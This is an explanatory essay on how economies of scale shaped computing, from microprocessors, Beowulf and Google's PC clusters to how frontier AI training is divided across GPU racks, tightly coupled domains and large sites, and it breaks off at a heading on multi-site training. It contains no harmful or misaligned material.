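The microprocessor changed which computers were cheap to make. Designing a processor costs about the same whether the manufacturer sells a thousand or ten million. Suppose a design costs $100 million. If the company sells 10 million chips, the design adds $10 to the cost of each, and with $40 of manufacturing cost, each chip costs $50. If another company spends the same amount designing a special processor for large computers and sells 2,000, the design alone adds $50,000 to the cost of each. The special processor would have to be at least a thousand times as fast as the microprocessor to match its cost per calculation.

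*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) describes a cycle in which computer sales paid for better chips. Early computers were worth their high price only to a few users, such as the military and the space programme. As chip makers invested in improvements, computing became cheaper and more industries bought computers. Their purchases paid for further improvements.

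*The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, The Next Platform's account of Thompson and Spanuth's work, explains that a specialised design had to earn back its costs before ordinary chips caught up. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years, a special processor that starts out four times as fast loses its lead in four years. The makers of ordinary chips could also spread the cost of shrinking their transistors over millions of processors. Those costs included new factories, whose price rose by 11% a year for 25 years to about $7 billion in 2017.

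So economies of scale now came from making many identical chips rather than from building larger computers. Small computers benefited first because they sold in the largest numbers. Makers of large computers could use the same chips, but a machine a hundred times as fast needed at least a hundred times as many, plus the equipment to connect them. If 2.2 times the hardware gives 1.8 times the performance, as in Amdahl's figures, *a* is about 1.34, well into diseconomies of scale. Amdahl preferred a single, larger processor, but few customers could justify buying one once the cheapest fast processor was a mass-produced chip. Large servers later compared poorly with clusters of ordinary PCs for the same reason.

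### What stayed cheaper at large scale

Besides the computer itself, the owner pays for a building, electricity, cooling and staff, and these costs have their own economies of scale. Selwyn found that total running costs in the government installations, including rent for the computer, rose roughly as rent to the power 0.77. Total costs averaged about six times the rent in the group with the smallest computers and less than twice the rent in the group with the largest.

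These savings came on top of any saving on the machine. Under Grosch's law, an installation that paid twice the rent got four times the computing, while its total costs were only about 1.7 times as high, so each calculation cost about 58% less. Even if the law was false and twice the rent bought only twice the computing, each calculation would still cost about 15% less, because total costs would still be only about 1.7 times as high.

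Musgrave found a similar advantage among 115 university computer centres, using data from 1965. Their costs rose as output to the power 0.43, a larger saving from scale than under the "six-tenths rule" that engineers used for chemical plants and other factories. But Musgrave estimated output from the processor's speed and the hours it ran, so the figure is a poor guide to how much useful work the centres did. He also warned against extrapolating beyond the sizes in the sample, since nobody should expect the cost of a calculation to approach zero if one giant computer did all the world's work.

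Most organisations in Selwyn's time nevertheless ran small computers of their own. Managers wanted control over the machine and its data, and moving programs to a different type of computer was expensive. Sharing a large computer also required extra hardware, which could cost more than the basic processing equipment, and software that might cost $6 million. Yet Selwyn examined nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing firms and concluded that users were behaving as if large machines had real economies of scale. He recommended that the government remove barriers to sharing large computers.

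Modern data centres have the same split between machines and facilities. O'Reilly's *Economies of Scale* points out that a cloud provider can buy larger power, cooling and network equipment at a lower cost per unit of capacity, but it adds computing capacity mostly by installing more of the same servers. Large operators' savings on staff don't depend on the machine either. In 2002, according to ACM Queue, Google employed one person for every 400 servers, while other companies reported needing an administrator for every 100. If an administrator costs $100,000 a year, Google's ratio works out to $250 per server a year and the other companies' to $1,000, even if the servers are identical.

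Jones adds bulk discounts, which depend on how much a company buys. A company that orders 100,000 servers gets the same discount whether it installs them in one building or twenty. Savings on cooling and power equipment depend on having many servers at the same site, so spreading computers over many sites reduces those savings. Spreading them over many owners can also lose the discount, unless the owners buy together.

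## Why did clusters replace big machines?

By the late 1980s, mass production had made microprocessors the cheapest source of calculations, but a customer who needed the computing power of a thousand of them still had to get them all working on one job. The usual solution was a cluster, a group of computers that work as one system by exchanging messages over a network. Between about 1990 and 2005, clusters took over most of scientific supercomputing and the largest web services.

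### Vector machines and killer micros

From the mid-1970s the fastest scientific computers were vector machines. An ordinary, or scalar, processor adds one pair of numbers at a time. A vector processor adds two whole rows of numbers with a single instruction, streaming them through its circuits without pausing. This suits a weather model, which repeats the same arithmetic at a huge number of points. Bell's *A Brief History of Supercomputing* calls the Cray-1 of 1976 the first practical vector processor. It cost about $3 million and had a peak speed of 100 million FLOP per second.

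In October 1989, Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicted the end of supercomputers built from custom processors, in an online discussion titled *Attack of Killer Micros*. He said that the best microprocessors already beat supercomputers on scalar programs and would beat them on vector programs within a few years. He expected future supercomputers to contain hundreds or thousands of commodity microprocessors, with their makers designing little except the network that connected them.

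John McCalpin of Florida State University replied that some of his programs ran more than 100 times faster on an ETA-10G, a vector supercomputer, than on a fast microprocessor. A job that took hundreds of hours on the ETA would have taken the microprocessor over a year. He also doubted that commodity chips would ever have enough memory bandwidth. A vector unit has to move 24 bytes every clock cycle, reading two eight-byte numbers and writing one, and few buyers of ordinary computers would pay for that.

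But the ETA was only 20 times faster than a new desk-side vector computer, so McCalpin worked out that he would finish sooner with the small machine running day and night unless he could get more than 1.2 hours a day on the ETA. Another participant, George Seibel, argued more generally that performance per dollar mattered to most users because almost everyone shared a supercomputer.

Brooks was right about the direction. A month later, Brooks reported that even the head of Cray Research had called the progress of microprocessors "astounding", and the Los Angeles Times (1991) described Cray-style machines as on their way to extinction. *What's Next in High-Performance Computing?* (Bell and Gray, 2002) reports that in 2001 vector machines made up only 10% of the Top500, a list of the world's fastest computers. Clusters of microprocessors made up the other 90%, although a vector processor still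 had six to eight times the peak speed of a microprocessor.

Besides price, US trade policy pushed American laboratories towards clusters by keeping out Japanese vector machines, which were by then the best available. But most of the Top500 machines outside the United States were also IBM clusters, so trade policy can't explain the whole change. Bell also blames Cray Research for keeping an expensive chip technology too long and for trying to support three incompatible designs.

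### Beowulf

The clusters of the early 1990s were mostly expensive products with their own networks and software. ARPA, the US defence research agency, began funding new parallel designs in 1983 and supported about 20 research projects and 40 companies. Bell and Gray write that nearly all of these efforts had failed by the mid-1990s. Universities had also tried linking workstations, but the Computer History Museum's *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters* explains that few such systems existed because of cost, customised hardware and proprietary software.

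Managers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wanted a $50,000 workstation that could sustain a billion FLOP per second. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Don Becker, part of a small group there, connected 16 PC processors with standard office network equipment, ran the free operating system Linux on them, and named the result Beowulf. Bell and Gray say this machine met the goal, but Cohen (1999) says in NASA's *Computing with Beowulf* that it reached only a twentieth of the target speed. Two other laboratories met the target in 1996 with newer processors and a network ten times as fast.

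The design spread because anyone could copy it. Ridge, Becker and colleagues stress in *Beowulf* that no single company owned the design and that many suppliers sold interchangeable parts. No two Beowulfs were alike, but they all ran the same software, so a scientist could write a program once and keep it through several generations of hardware. Each earlier parallel computer had needed its own programs, and few customers wanted to rewrite everything for a machine whose maker might soon close.

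Goddard later built a 128-processor Beowulf for $210,000. According to Cohen, it divided a large satellite image into regions such as forest and water in 1.4 hours, while 512 processors of the laboratory's Cray T3E took 1.8 hours. The program's author estimated that the Beowulf was 130 times more cost-effective. The T3E was also a cluster of microprocessors, so this compares a commodity cluster with a specialised one, whose price included a much faster network. The image program hardly used the network. A Goddard cosmologist's job needed it even less, because he ran a different model of the universe on each of 96 processors. His study took a little over a day instead of three months.

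### What the cheaper processors delivered

Bell and Gray put the price of a commodity processor, including its share of the rest of the cluster, at $3,000. Makers of proprietary systems charged up to $30,000 per processor. But clusters typically reached only 5% to 15% of their peak speed on real programs, while shared-memory machines reached 30% to 50%. Processors in a shared-memory machine can read each other's results from memory as soon as they are written, whereas processors in a cluster have to send them as messages.

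If every processor had the same peak speed, $30,000 spent on one processor in a shared-memory machine, at the top price, would deliver 0.3 to 0.5 times that speed. The same money spent on ten processors in a cluster would deliver 0.5 to 1.5 times that speed in total. The cluster's tenfold advantage in price therefore shrinks to an advantage in speed per dollar of between zero and fivefold. If the proprietary processor cost $15,000, the cluster would deliver less speed per dollar on some programs.

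The low percentages come largely from processors waiting for data. Bell and Gray estimate that communication between the machines in a cluster is 10 to 1,000 times slower than access to a machine's own memory. If one access in a hundred goes to another machine and takes 1,000 times as long, the average access takes about 11 times as long as a local one. Programmers can hide some of the delay by giving the processor other work while it waits, but Ridge and colleagues warn that such programs are much harder to write.

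The running costs of a cluster were also easy to understate. Supercomputer centres paid for space, cooling and staff, which multiplied the cost by two to five. A laboratory with its own cluster needed the same things, but its university usually provided them free.

Bell and Gray still expected clusters to replace big machines, but they were uneasy about it. Car-crash simulations and older climate models needed a large shared memory, and the two men feared that nobody would keep designing machines for such work.

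### Google's cluster

Web search suited clusters far better. A typical Google query in 2003 read hundreds of megabytes of data and took tens of billions of processor cycles, and Google had to answer thousands of queries a second at peak times. According to Barroso and colleagues, it handled this load with more than 15,000 PCs.

Search queries are independent of one another, like requests for the online shop's product pages, so Google could handle twice as many with about twice as many machines.

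Google also split the index, the list of which pages contain which words. Each piece, or shard, covered a random selection of web pages. Every query went to one machine per shard, these machines all searched at the same time, and another machine merged their results. If 100 shards each returned their ten best pages, the merging machine would have to sort only 1,000 entries, however many pages the shards covered. Because machines holding different shards didn't need to communicate with each other, the speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of shards. Google could therefore make up for slow processors by using more shards.

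Google stored each shard on several machines. Copies are usually hard to keep consistent when data changes, as with the shop's stock count, but searches only read the index. While updating one copy, Google could send queries to the others.

The copies also kept searches running when machines failed, because the load balancer sent a failed machine's queries to other machines with the same shard. At this size, Google would have needed such software even with better hardware. If a PC fails once every three years on average, 15,000 of them produce about 14 failures a day, and machines three times as reliable would still produce four or five. Google already needed the copies for capacity, so it could skip spare power supplies and other protective hardware at almost no extra cost.

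Barroso and colleagues compared prices from late 2002:

| | Rack of 88 small servers | One large server |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $278,000 | $758,000 |
| Processors (all 2 GHz) | 176 | 8 |
| Memory | 176 GB | 64 GB |
| Disk space | 7 TB | 8 TB |
| Price per processor | about $1,600 | about $95,000 |

Much of the price difference paid for the large server's reliability and the fast connections among its processors, and Google needed neither. A bank that updates accounts all day might need both. Barroso and colleagues write that large shared-memory machines are worth their price when processors must communicate a lot for each calculation, when nobody can predict how the data should be divided, or when management and software licences cost much more than the hardware. Google wrote its own software and set up its servers identically, so maintaining 1,000 of them cost little more than maintaining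 100.

*Scale-up x Scale-out* (Michael, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) compared the two approaches at IBM by running an open-source search engine on two IBM systems, each with a list price of about $200,000. One was a server with 16 processors, and the other was a cluster of 14 small servers in a single chassis, with four processors each. The score was queries per second multiplied by the gigabytes searched, to give credit for covering more data. The cluster scored 15,840. The large server scored 1,100 when it ran one copy of the search program, hardly better than the 900 of a single small server. Its score rose to about 4,000 when it ran many copies, each with its own slice of the data.

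The cluster therefore delivered about four times the performance for the money, even compared with the large server at its best. Part of the original gap came from software that could not keep 16 processors busy, and dividing the work fixed that without changing the hardware. The cluster was harder to run, though, because administrators had to maintain 14 operating systems instead of one. IBM's researchers left customers to decide whether the extra speed was worth the trouble.

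### Amdahl's law

Almost all the work of a search can be divided among processors, but Amdahl argued in 1967 that most programs are different. He found that about 40% of the instructions in typical programs organised data, and this work seemed to have to happen in sequence. Even if programmers halved that share or did slightly better, extra processors would make a program at most five to seven times as fast.

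His paper contained no equation, but others have since turned the argument into what is now known as Amdahl's law. If *s* is the share of the work that must run serially (one step after another) and *N* is the number of machines, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

If a job takes 100 hours on one machine and 5% of it is serial, 95 hours of the work can be divided among several machines, but the other five hours must stay on one.

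| Machines | Serial part | Divided part | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 95 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 5 hours | 9.5 hours | 14.5 hours | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 57 minutes | 5.95 hours | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 6 minutes | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |

A thousand machines do the job less than 20 times as fast as one, and adding more can never make it 20 times as fast. Going from 100 machines to 1,000 saves only 51 minutes.

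The formula underestimates the running time because it leaves out communication between machines. If each machine adds ten seconds of coordination, 100 machines take about 6.2 hours in total and 1,000 machines take about 7.9 hours, so the larger cluster becomes the slower one.

Yet clusters with thousands of processors do useful work. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained why, using three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial. On 1,024 processors, Amdahl's law allows such programs speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, which he got by enlarging the problem along with the machine, as scientists do in practice. A weather forecaster who gets a faster computer usually makes a more detailed forecast and waits just as long for it. The extra detail adds work that can be divided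 among processors, while the serial part stays about the same.

Gustafson's result is consistent with Amdahl's formula. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson measured the serial share against the running time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's formula uses the time on a single processor. If 1,000 machines spend 5% of their time on serial work, the speed-up is about 950. If one machine ran the whole job, the same serial work would take about 0.005% of the time, and Amdahl's formula would also give 950. Clusters are therefore much better at doing more work in a given time than at finishing a fixed piece of work sooner.

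### When one machine was enough

After Google's success, many companies bought clusters for jobs far smaller than web search. They often used Hadoop, free software that divides a job among machines, then "shuffles" the intermediate results between them and combines them. Appuswamy, Gkantsidis and colleagues (2013), in *Nobody ever got fired for buying a cluster*, looked at 174,000 jobs that ran on one Microsoft cluster in a month. Half of them read less than 14 gigabytes of data, which a single server could easily hold in memory.

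They then ran 11 Hadoop jobs on a single server that cost about $25,000 and had 32 processor cores (a core is the part of a chip that runs a program) and 512 gigabytes of memory. The server beat a $19,000 cluster of eight workstations on nine jobs and was within 5% on the other two. A $38,000 cluster of 16 workstations was faster than the server on six jobs and slower on five, but it gave less performance per dollar.

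The difference in running time depended on how much data had to move between machines, as both Amdahl's critics and supporters would expect. In a 10-gigabyte sort, nearly every record has to move, and the shuffle took 67 seconds on the eight workstations but 4 seconds inside the server. In a job that summarised a log file, the machines exchanged almost nothing, and the cluster and the server took about the same time.

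The server did this well only after the researchers modified Hadoop, which ordinarily ran badly on a single machine. Their changes made the log job four times as fast and the sort seven times as fast. Even then, the server ran out of memory on sorts much larger than 100 gigabytes. At 100 gigabytes, the larger cluster already delivered 88% of the server's performance per dollar.

*Scalability! But at what COST?* (McSherry, Isard and Murray, 2015) compared published cluster systems with an even smaller machine, a 2014 laptop using one core. It defined a system's COST as the number of cores the system needed to beat a competent program on one core. The test data included a map of who followed whom on Twitter, with 42 million accounts and 1.5 billion links. One task was PageRank, which repeatedly scores each account by the scores of the accounts that link to it. The other was to find the groups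 of accounts connected by any chain of links. The cluster times came from earlier publications.

| System | Cores | PageRank | Connected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 seconds | 1,784 seconds |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 seconds | 200 seconds |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 seconds | 251 seconds |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Laptop, simplest program | 1 | 300 seconds | 153 seconds |
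| Laptop, improved program | 1 | 110 seconds | 15 seconds |

Only GraphLab beat the simplest laptop program on PageRank, and the improved laptop program beat GraphLab. The improved program stored the links in a better order, but reordering them took a further 179 seconds, so GraphLab would still have finished first on a single run. The laptop's advantage is clearer on the second task, where it used a better method that reads each link only once. The clusters used a method that was easy to divide among machines but did far more work.

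McSherry and colleagues concede that their comparisons are not always fair. The cluster systems can handle data too large for a laptop, and some keep running when a machine fails. One system, Naiad, also did relatively well, needing only 16 cores to beat the laptop at PageRank. They mainly criticize researchers who report only how much faster a system gets as cores are added, because a wasteful program can do very well by that measure if the wasted work is easy to divide among the machines.

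All of this is consistent with Google's experience. Scaling out works better than scaling up when the job is too big for one machine and divides into parts that need little communication. Search met both conditions. Many Hadoop jobs were small enough for one machine, and social networks are hard to divide because any split cuts many links. The amount of communication a cluster can handle depends on its network, which its owner can spend more to improve, as the builders of today's AI clusters do.

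### Who owned the clusters

Cheap parts let small laboratories own a kind of supercomputer. Bell and Gray noted that even a high school could assemble a Beowulf cluster, and that a supercomputer centre typically gave a job 64 to 128 machines, about as many as most researchers could put in a cluster of their own.

The largest clusters became concentrated in fewer centres. Bell and Gray estimated that a centre needed at least 1,000 machines less than two years old to offer more than a laboratory could build for itself. The US National Science Foundation had opened five centres in 1985 but could not keep them all up to date. In 1999 it cut the number to two so that each could afford a leading machine.

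Web search concentrated ownership much further, since a search engine needs an index of the whole web before it can answer its first query well. In the summer of 1999, Google had 112 servers and ordered 1,680 more, all made from desktop parts. The Next Platform later put its total at well over a million. The same article recalls Jim Gray's 1994 forecast that small computers would create demand for expensive ones, because "billions of clients mean millions of servers". Some people at the time expected small computers to put an end to expensive ones. *Google on 'The Data Center as a Computer'* (Miller, 2009) reported that two Google engineers, Barroso and Hölzle, had published *The Datacenter as a Computer*, a book on the design of "warehouse-scale machines".

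## How is frontier training hardware built today?

Developers already scale out frontier training. A run is far too large for one processor, so they divide it among thousands of accelerators, much as Google divided its search index among PCs. In 2017 researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, on 8 GPUs in 12 hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Runs rarely last longer than six months, because the hardware and methods go out of date, so most growth in training compute has to come from more and faster chips.

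An AI cluster differs from Google's PC clusters mainly in its network, because accelerators in a training run exchange results constantly. The amount depends on how the developer divides the work.

### Four ways to divide a training run

In data parallelism, copies of the model train on different text and pool their gradients only once per training step. This alone isn't enough for a large model, because a copy doesn't fit on one GPU. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, since the GPU stores gradients and running averages as well as weights. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, and NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has 0.288 terabytes.

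A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, often around a hundred, and pipeline parallelism divides these layers among GPUs. One GPU holds the first few layers and passes its results to a second GPU, which holds the next few. The GPUs exchange little data, but only one would work at a time if all the text went through together. Developers therefore split the text into small batches and feed them in one after another, so that different GPUs can work on different batches at the same time.

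Tensor parallelism splits the work within a layer across several GPUs. Most of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Each GPU holds a slice of the same matrix and computes part of every result. The GPUs have to combine these parts after every one or two multiplications before any of them can continue.

Splitting a model **by expert** works only for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, such as 2 out of 64, so the model can store far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Developers spread the experts over different GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back in every such layer. This traffic depends on the text, so nobody can plan it in advance.

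Developers combine these methods because the GPU counts multiply. Falcon-180B, an earlier open-weight model, was trained as 64 copies, each divided into 8 groups of layers, with 8 GPUs sharing each group. That used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs, and no single method had to split the work more than 64 ways.

### Why some divisions stay inside a rack

NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack and joins them with NVLink, the company's own network. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second for each GPU's NVLink connection and 0.45 terabytes per second for its connection to the network outside the rack, which makes NVLink 6.7 times as fast.

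Other published figures give different ratios. At the launch in January 2026, NVIDIA listed 3.6 terabytes per second for NVLink, counting traffic in both directions, or 1.8 each way. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second between racks, counting only one direction. The ratio in each direction was therefore 9 to 1, though dividing the listed figures directly gives 18 to 1. StorageReview's figures also give 9 to 1 for the previous generation.

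An example shows how the difference affects each method. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters in 100 layers, and represents each token between layers as 10,000 two-byte numbers. One copy of the model occupies 80 GPUs, in ten groups of eight. Each group holds ten layers and splits each layer across its eight GPUs. If the copy processes 100,000 tokens per step, and each GPU sustains half of Rubin's listed 16-bit speed, the arithmetic takes about 0.4 seconds per step. The table shows the communication for a GPU in the middle of the pipeline, at the current listed speeds.

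| Division | Data each GPU sends per step | Time over NVLink | Time between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | 5 GB | 0.003 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| By layer | 4 GB | 0.003 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Within a layer | 140 GB | 0.09 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

Gradients and pipeline results can cross between racks with little slowdown. If a layer were split across racks, communication would take longer than the arithmetic, and the GPUs couldn't easily do other work in the meantime because they need the combined result to continue. Developers therefore split layers only among GPUs on the fastest links. Expert parallelism also benefits from those links because it sends data out and back in each layer.

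A group of accelerators joined this closely is called a tightly coupled domain, and its size depends partly on wiring. NVLink runs over copper, whose signal deteriorates beyond about a metre, according to an article on a Chinese trade site (Tao, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). Optical fibre reaches further but adds cost and parts that can fail. Nvidia therefore uses copper where possible and optics only where necessary, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) in *Nvidia*.

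### Scale-up, scale-out and scale-across

The industry has adapted the vocabulary of the 1990s to these networks:

- Scale-up means adding accelerators to a tightly coupled domain.
- Scale-out means connecting many domains within a data centre.
- Scale-across, a term NVIDIA promoted in 2025, means connecting data centres at different sites.

The industry's use of "scaling up" can confuse a reader who knows the older definitions. NVIDIA's earlier standard server joined 8 GPUs by NVLink, and the NVL72 joins 72. The industry calls this scaling up because the NVLink domain got bigger, but someone who counts each GPU as a machine would call it scaling out, because NVIDIA added machines.

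### How large the domains are

Google and Huawei build much larger domains than NVIDIA. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two Google chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i mainly for running models. Huawei calls its domains supernodes. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports how many Huawei says are already installed, and *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) reports that the next supernode fills 220 racks.

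| System | Accelerators per domain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | In full production |
| Google TPU 8i | Up to 1,152 | Announced April 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | Announced April 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 384 | More than 1,000 supernodes deployed |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Up to 8,192 | 1,024-chip system exhibited |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 15,488 | Unveiled September 2026 |

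These chip counts are a poor guide to computing power. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives a peak of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic for the Ascend 950. That figure appears to describe the exhibited system, which has 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets. A single NVIDIA rack of 72 GPUs is listed at about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for 4-bit training. Export controls keep Huawei from using the best chip factories, and it makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

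The chips within each domain are also connected differently. In NVIDIA's rack, switches connect every GPU to every other. The TPU 8t's network is a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. In a grid of 1,024 chips (8 × 8 × 16), the longest trip takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The grid works well for ordinary training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, and less well for mixture-of-experts models, where any chip may have to send data to any other. Google gave the TPU 8i a different layout, which cuts the longest trip among the same number of chips to seven hops.

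NVIDIA plans domains of 144, 576 and eventually 1,152 GPUs, but they are hard to build. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the 144-GPU rack had slipped to 2028 because of a circuit board that is difficult to manufacture. NVIDIA denied any delay, according to Li's *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (2026). According to Long's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, SemiAnalysis also said that NVIDIA had cancelled a design with two 72-GPU racks back to back because cloud companies objected to its odd layout and the work of maintaining it.

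### Big machines or clusters?

Some of this looks like a return to the big machine. NVIDIA describes the NVL72 as "one rack-scale accelerator" and says that NVLink can form "a data-center-sized GPU". Tao writes that Huawei has squeezed 8,192 cards into one computer, and contrasts this with the scale-out approach of linking separate servers. The exhibited supernode gives its chips a single 256-terabyte memory space, a feature that buyers of large shared-memory servers used to pay for. The links are proprietary too. A Beowulf's owner could buy network cards from any supplier, whereas NVLink belongs to NVIDIA, Lingqu to Huawei and the TPU interconnect to Google. (NVIDIA does now let some other companies' chips connect to NVLink.)

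Tao supports the case for larger domains with Llama 3.1's training run, in which failures caused 419 interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. This is weak evidence, because any system with 16,000 accelerators has many parts that can break, whichever network joins them. But failures do disrupt training more than web search, because every GPU may have to wait for the one that stopped.

The whole installation is still a cluster. A run on 16,000 GPUs would need more than 220 NVL72 racks. Google can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, about 14 full domains, in one network, and says its software can spread a run over more than a million chips in several such networks. In each case the builder adds capacity by installing more of the same racks, and the software still has to divide the work and pass messages between domains. Mass-producing one chip design also still saves money.

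AI training has already moved from one large machine to many, but builders no longer rely on commodity hardware the way they did for Beowulf clusters. AI accelerators cost too much to leave waiting for data, as a Beowulf's cheap processors could be, so it makes sense to spend heavily on the network. The large scale-up domain revives part of the old supercomputer as a component of a much larger system.

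### The data-movement limit

If communication grows faster than arithmetic, clusters can't expand indefinitely. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated that, with the technology of the time, a three-month training run could not use its hardware efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Splitting the work into ever smaller pieces eventually makes each GPU spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations, but the GPU reads and writes only about 3*d*² numbers. If a developer halves *d* to spread the work over more GPUs, each piece has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so the GPU moves twice as much data per operation.

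Beyond that point a developer could still train larger models by paying for idle hardware. A second limit, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, comes from latency, and money can't remove it. Epoch AI's version of the calculation goes like this:

1. A model with 120 layers, split within each layer, needs about 480 exchanges per training step, four for each layer.
2. If each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many GPUs there are.
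3. Three months has room for about 1.8 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. A common rule for the best use of computation is 20 tokens per parameter, which allows a model of roughly 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The easiest way around this limit is to process more tokens per step, so that the run needs fewer steps. Past a certain batch size, though, the extra tokens improve the gradient very little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batch size would grow fairly slowly. A few days before their paper came out, other researchers published a more favourable formula. Using that formula, Epoch AI raised the efficient limit 150-fold, from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The original figure was therefore not a firm ceiling, because it depended heavily on the assumption about batch size.

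Hardware has also changed since 2024, with mixed effects. Larger domains let developers split layers among more GPUs. Huawei reports a latency of 3 microseconds across its supernode. If that held for a whole exchange, the latency limit would allow three times as many parameters and nine times as much computation. But arithmetic speed has grown faster than link speed. Between NVIDIA's last two generations, 4-bit training speed per GPU rose 3.5 times according to launch figures, while the links inside and between racks only doubled in speed. Epoch AI noticed the same imbalance in an earlier pair of NVIDIA chips.

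The limit also matters more now because sites are becoming large enough to reach it. Epoch AI put the largest known run in 2024 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and expected developers to reach 2 × 10²⁸ in around three years, though at its own growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year, that 400-fold increase would take closer to four. NVIDIA's figures imply that a 1-gigawatt site could hold about 400,000 Rubin GPUs. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. The estimate of the limit casts doubt on whether so many GPUs could sustain 40% on a single run.

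### Sites and spending

Companies usually describe AI sites by their electrical power, and announcements often mix capacity that is running with capacity that may exist years later. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, a site in Memphis that now belongs to SpaceX, was operating as the first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI, which studies satellite images of cooling equipment, doubted at the time that the site could run at that level.

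*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has finished building a 1-gigawatt data centre for Chinese-made chips and switched part of it on. At full load it would use as much electricity as about 750,000 households. But *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (中财网, 2026) reports that at least 10,000 chips had been installed by July. Even if each chip and its share of the cooling drew 5 kilowatts, twice what NVIDIA's figures imply for a Rubin GPU, 10,000 of them would use only 5% of a gigawatt.

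OpenAI's largest site is still a plan. In August 2026 the company signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own. The project includes at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, starting with a $33 billion power plant. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports that the first 800 megawatts of computing should start up in 2028 and that construction will continue through 2032. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, is guaranteeing part of the lease, so it bears some of the risk that OpenAI won't need them.

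| Site | Announced size | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1 gigawatt | Part or all; disputed in January 2026 |
| Z.ai's data centre | 1 gigawatt | Part, with at least 10,000 chips by July 2026 |
| Ohio campus (OpenAI) | 10 gigawatts | None; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

A small number of companies pay for frontier training hardware. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count. These budgets also cover warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and the machines that answer users' questions, so only part of the money goes to training.

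## Can one company train a model across distant sites?

The main reason to split a training run between sites is to get enough electricity. John Ketchum, the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists several obstacles to powering one large site. A request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build lines for one huge customer, because demand for AI could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. Even the largest American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A company that builds smaller data centres in several grid regions can use the spare power in each.

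Reliability is another reason, since one broken chip can hold up a whole run. If a company divides the chips into groups that depend less on each other, a failure stops only one group. The groups could all be in the same building, but the less they depend on each other, the farther apart they can be.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

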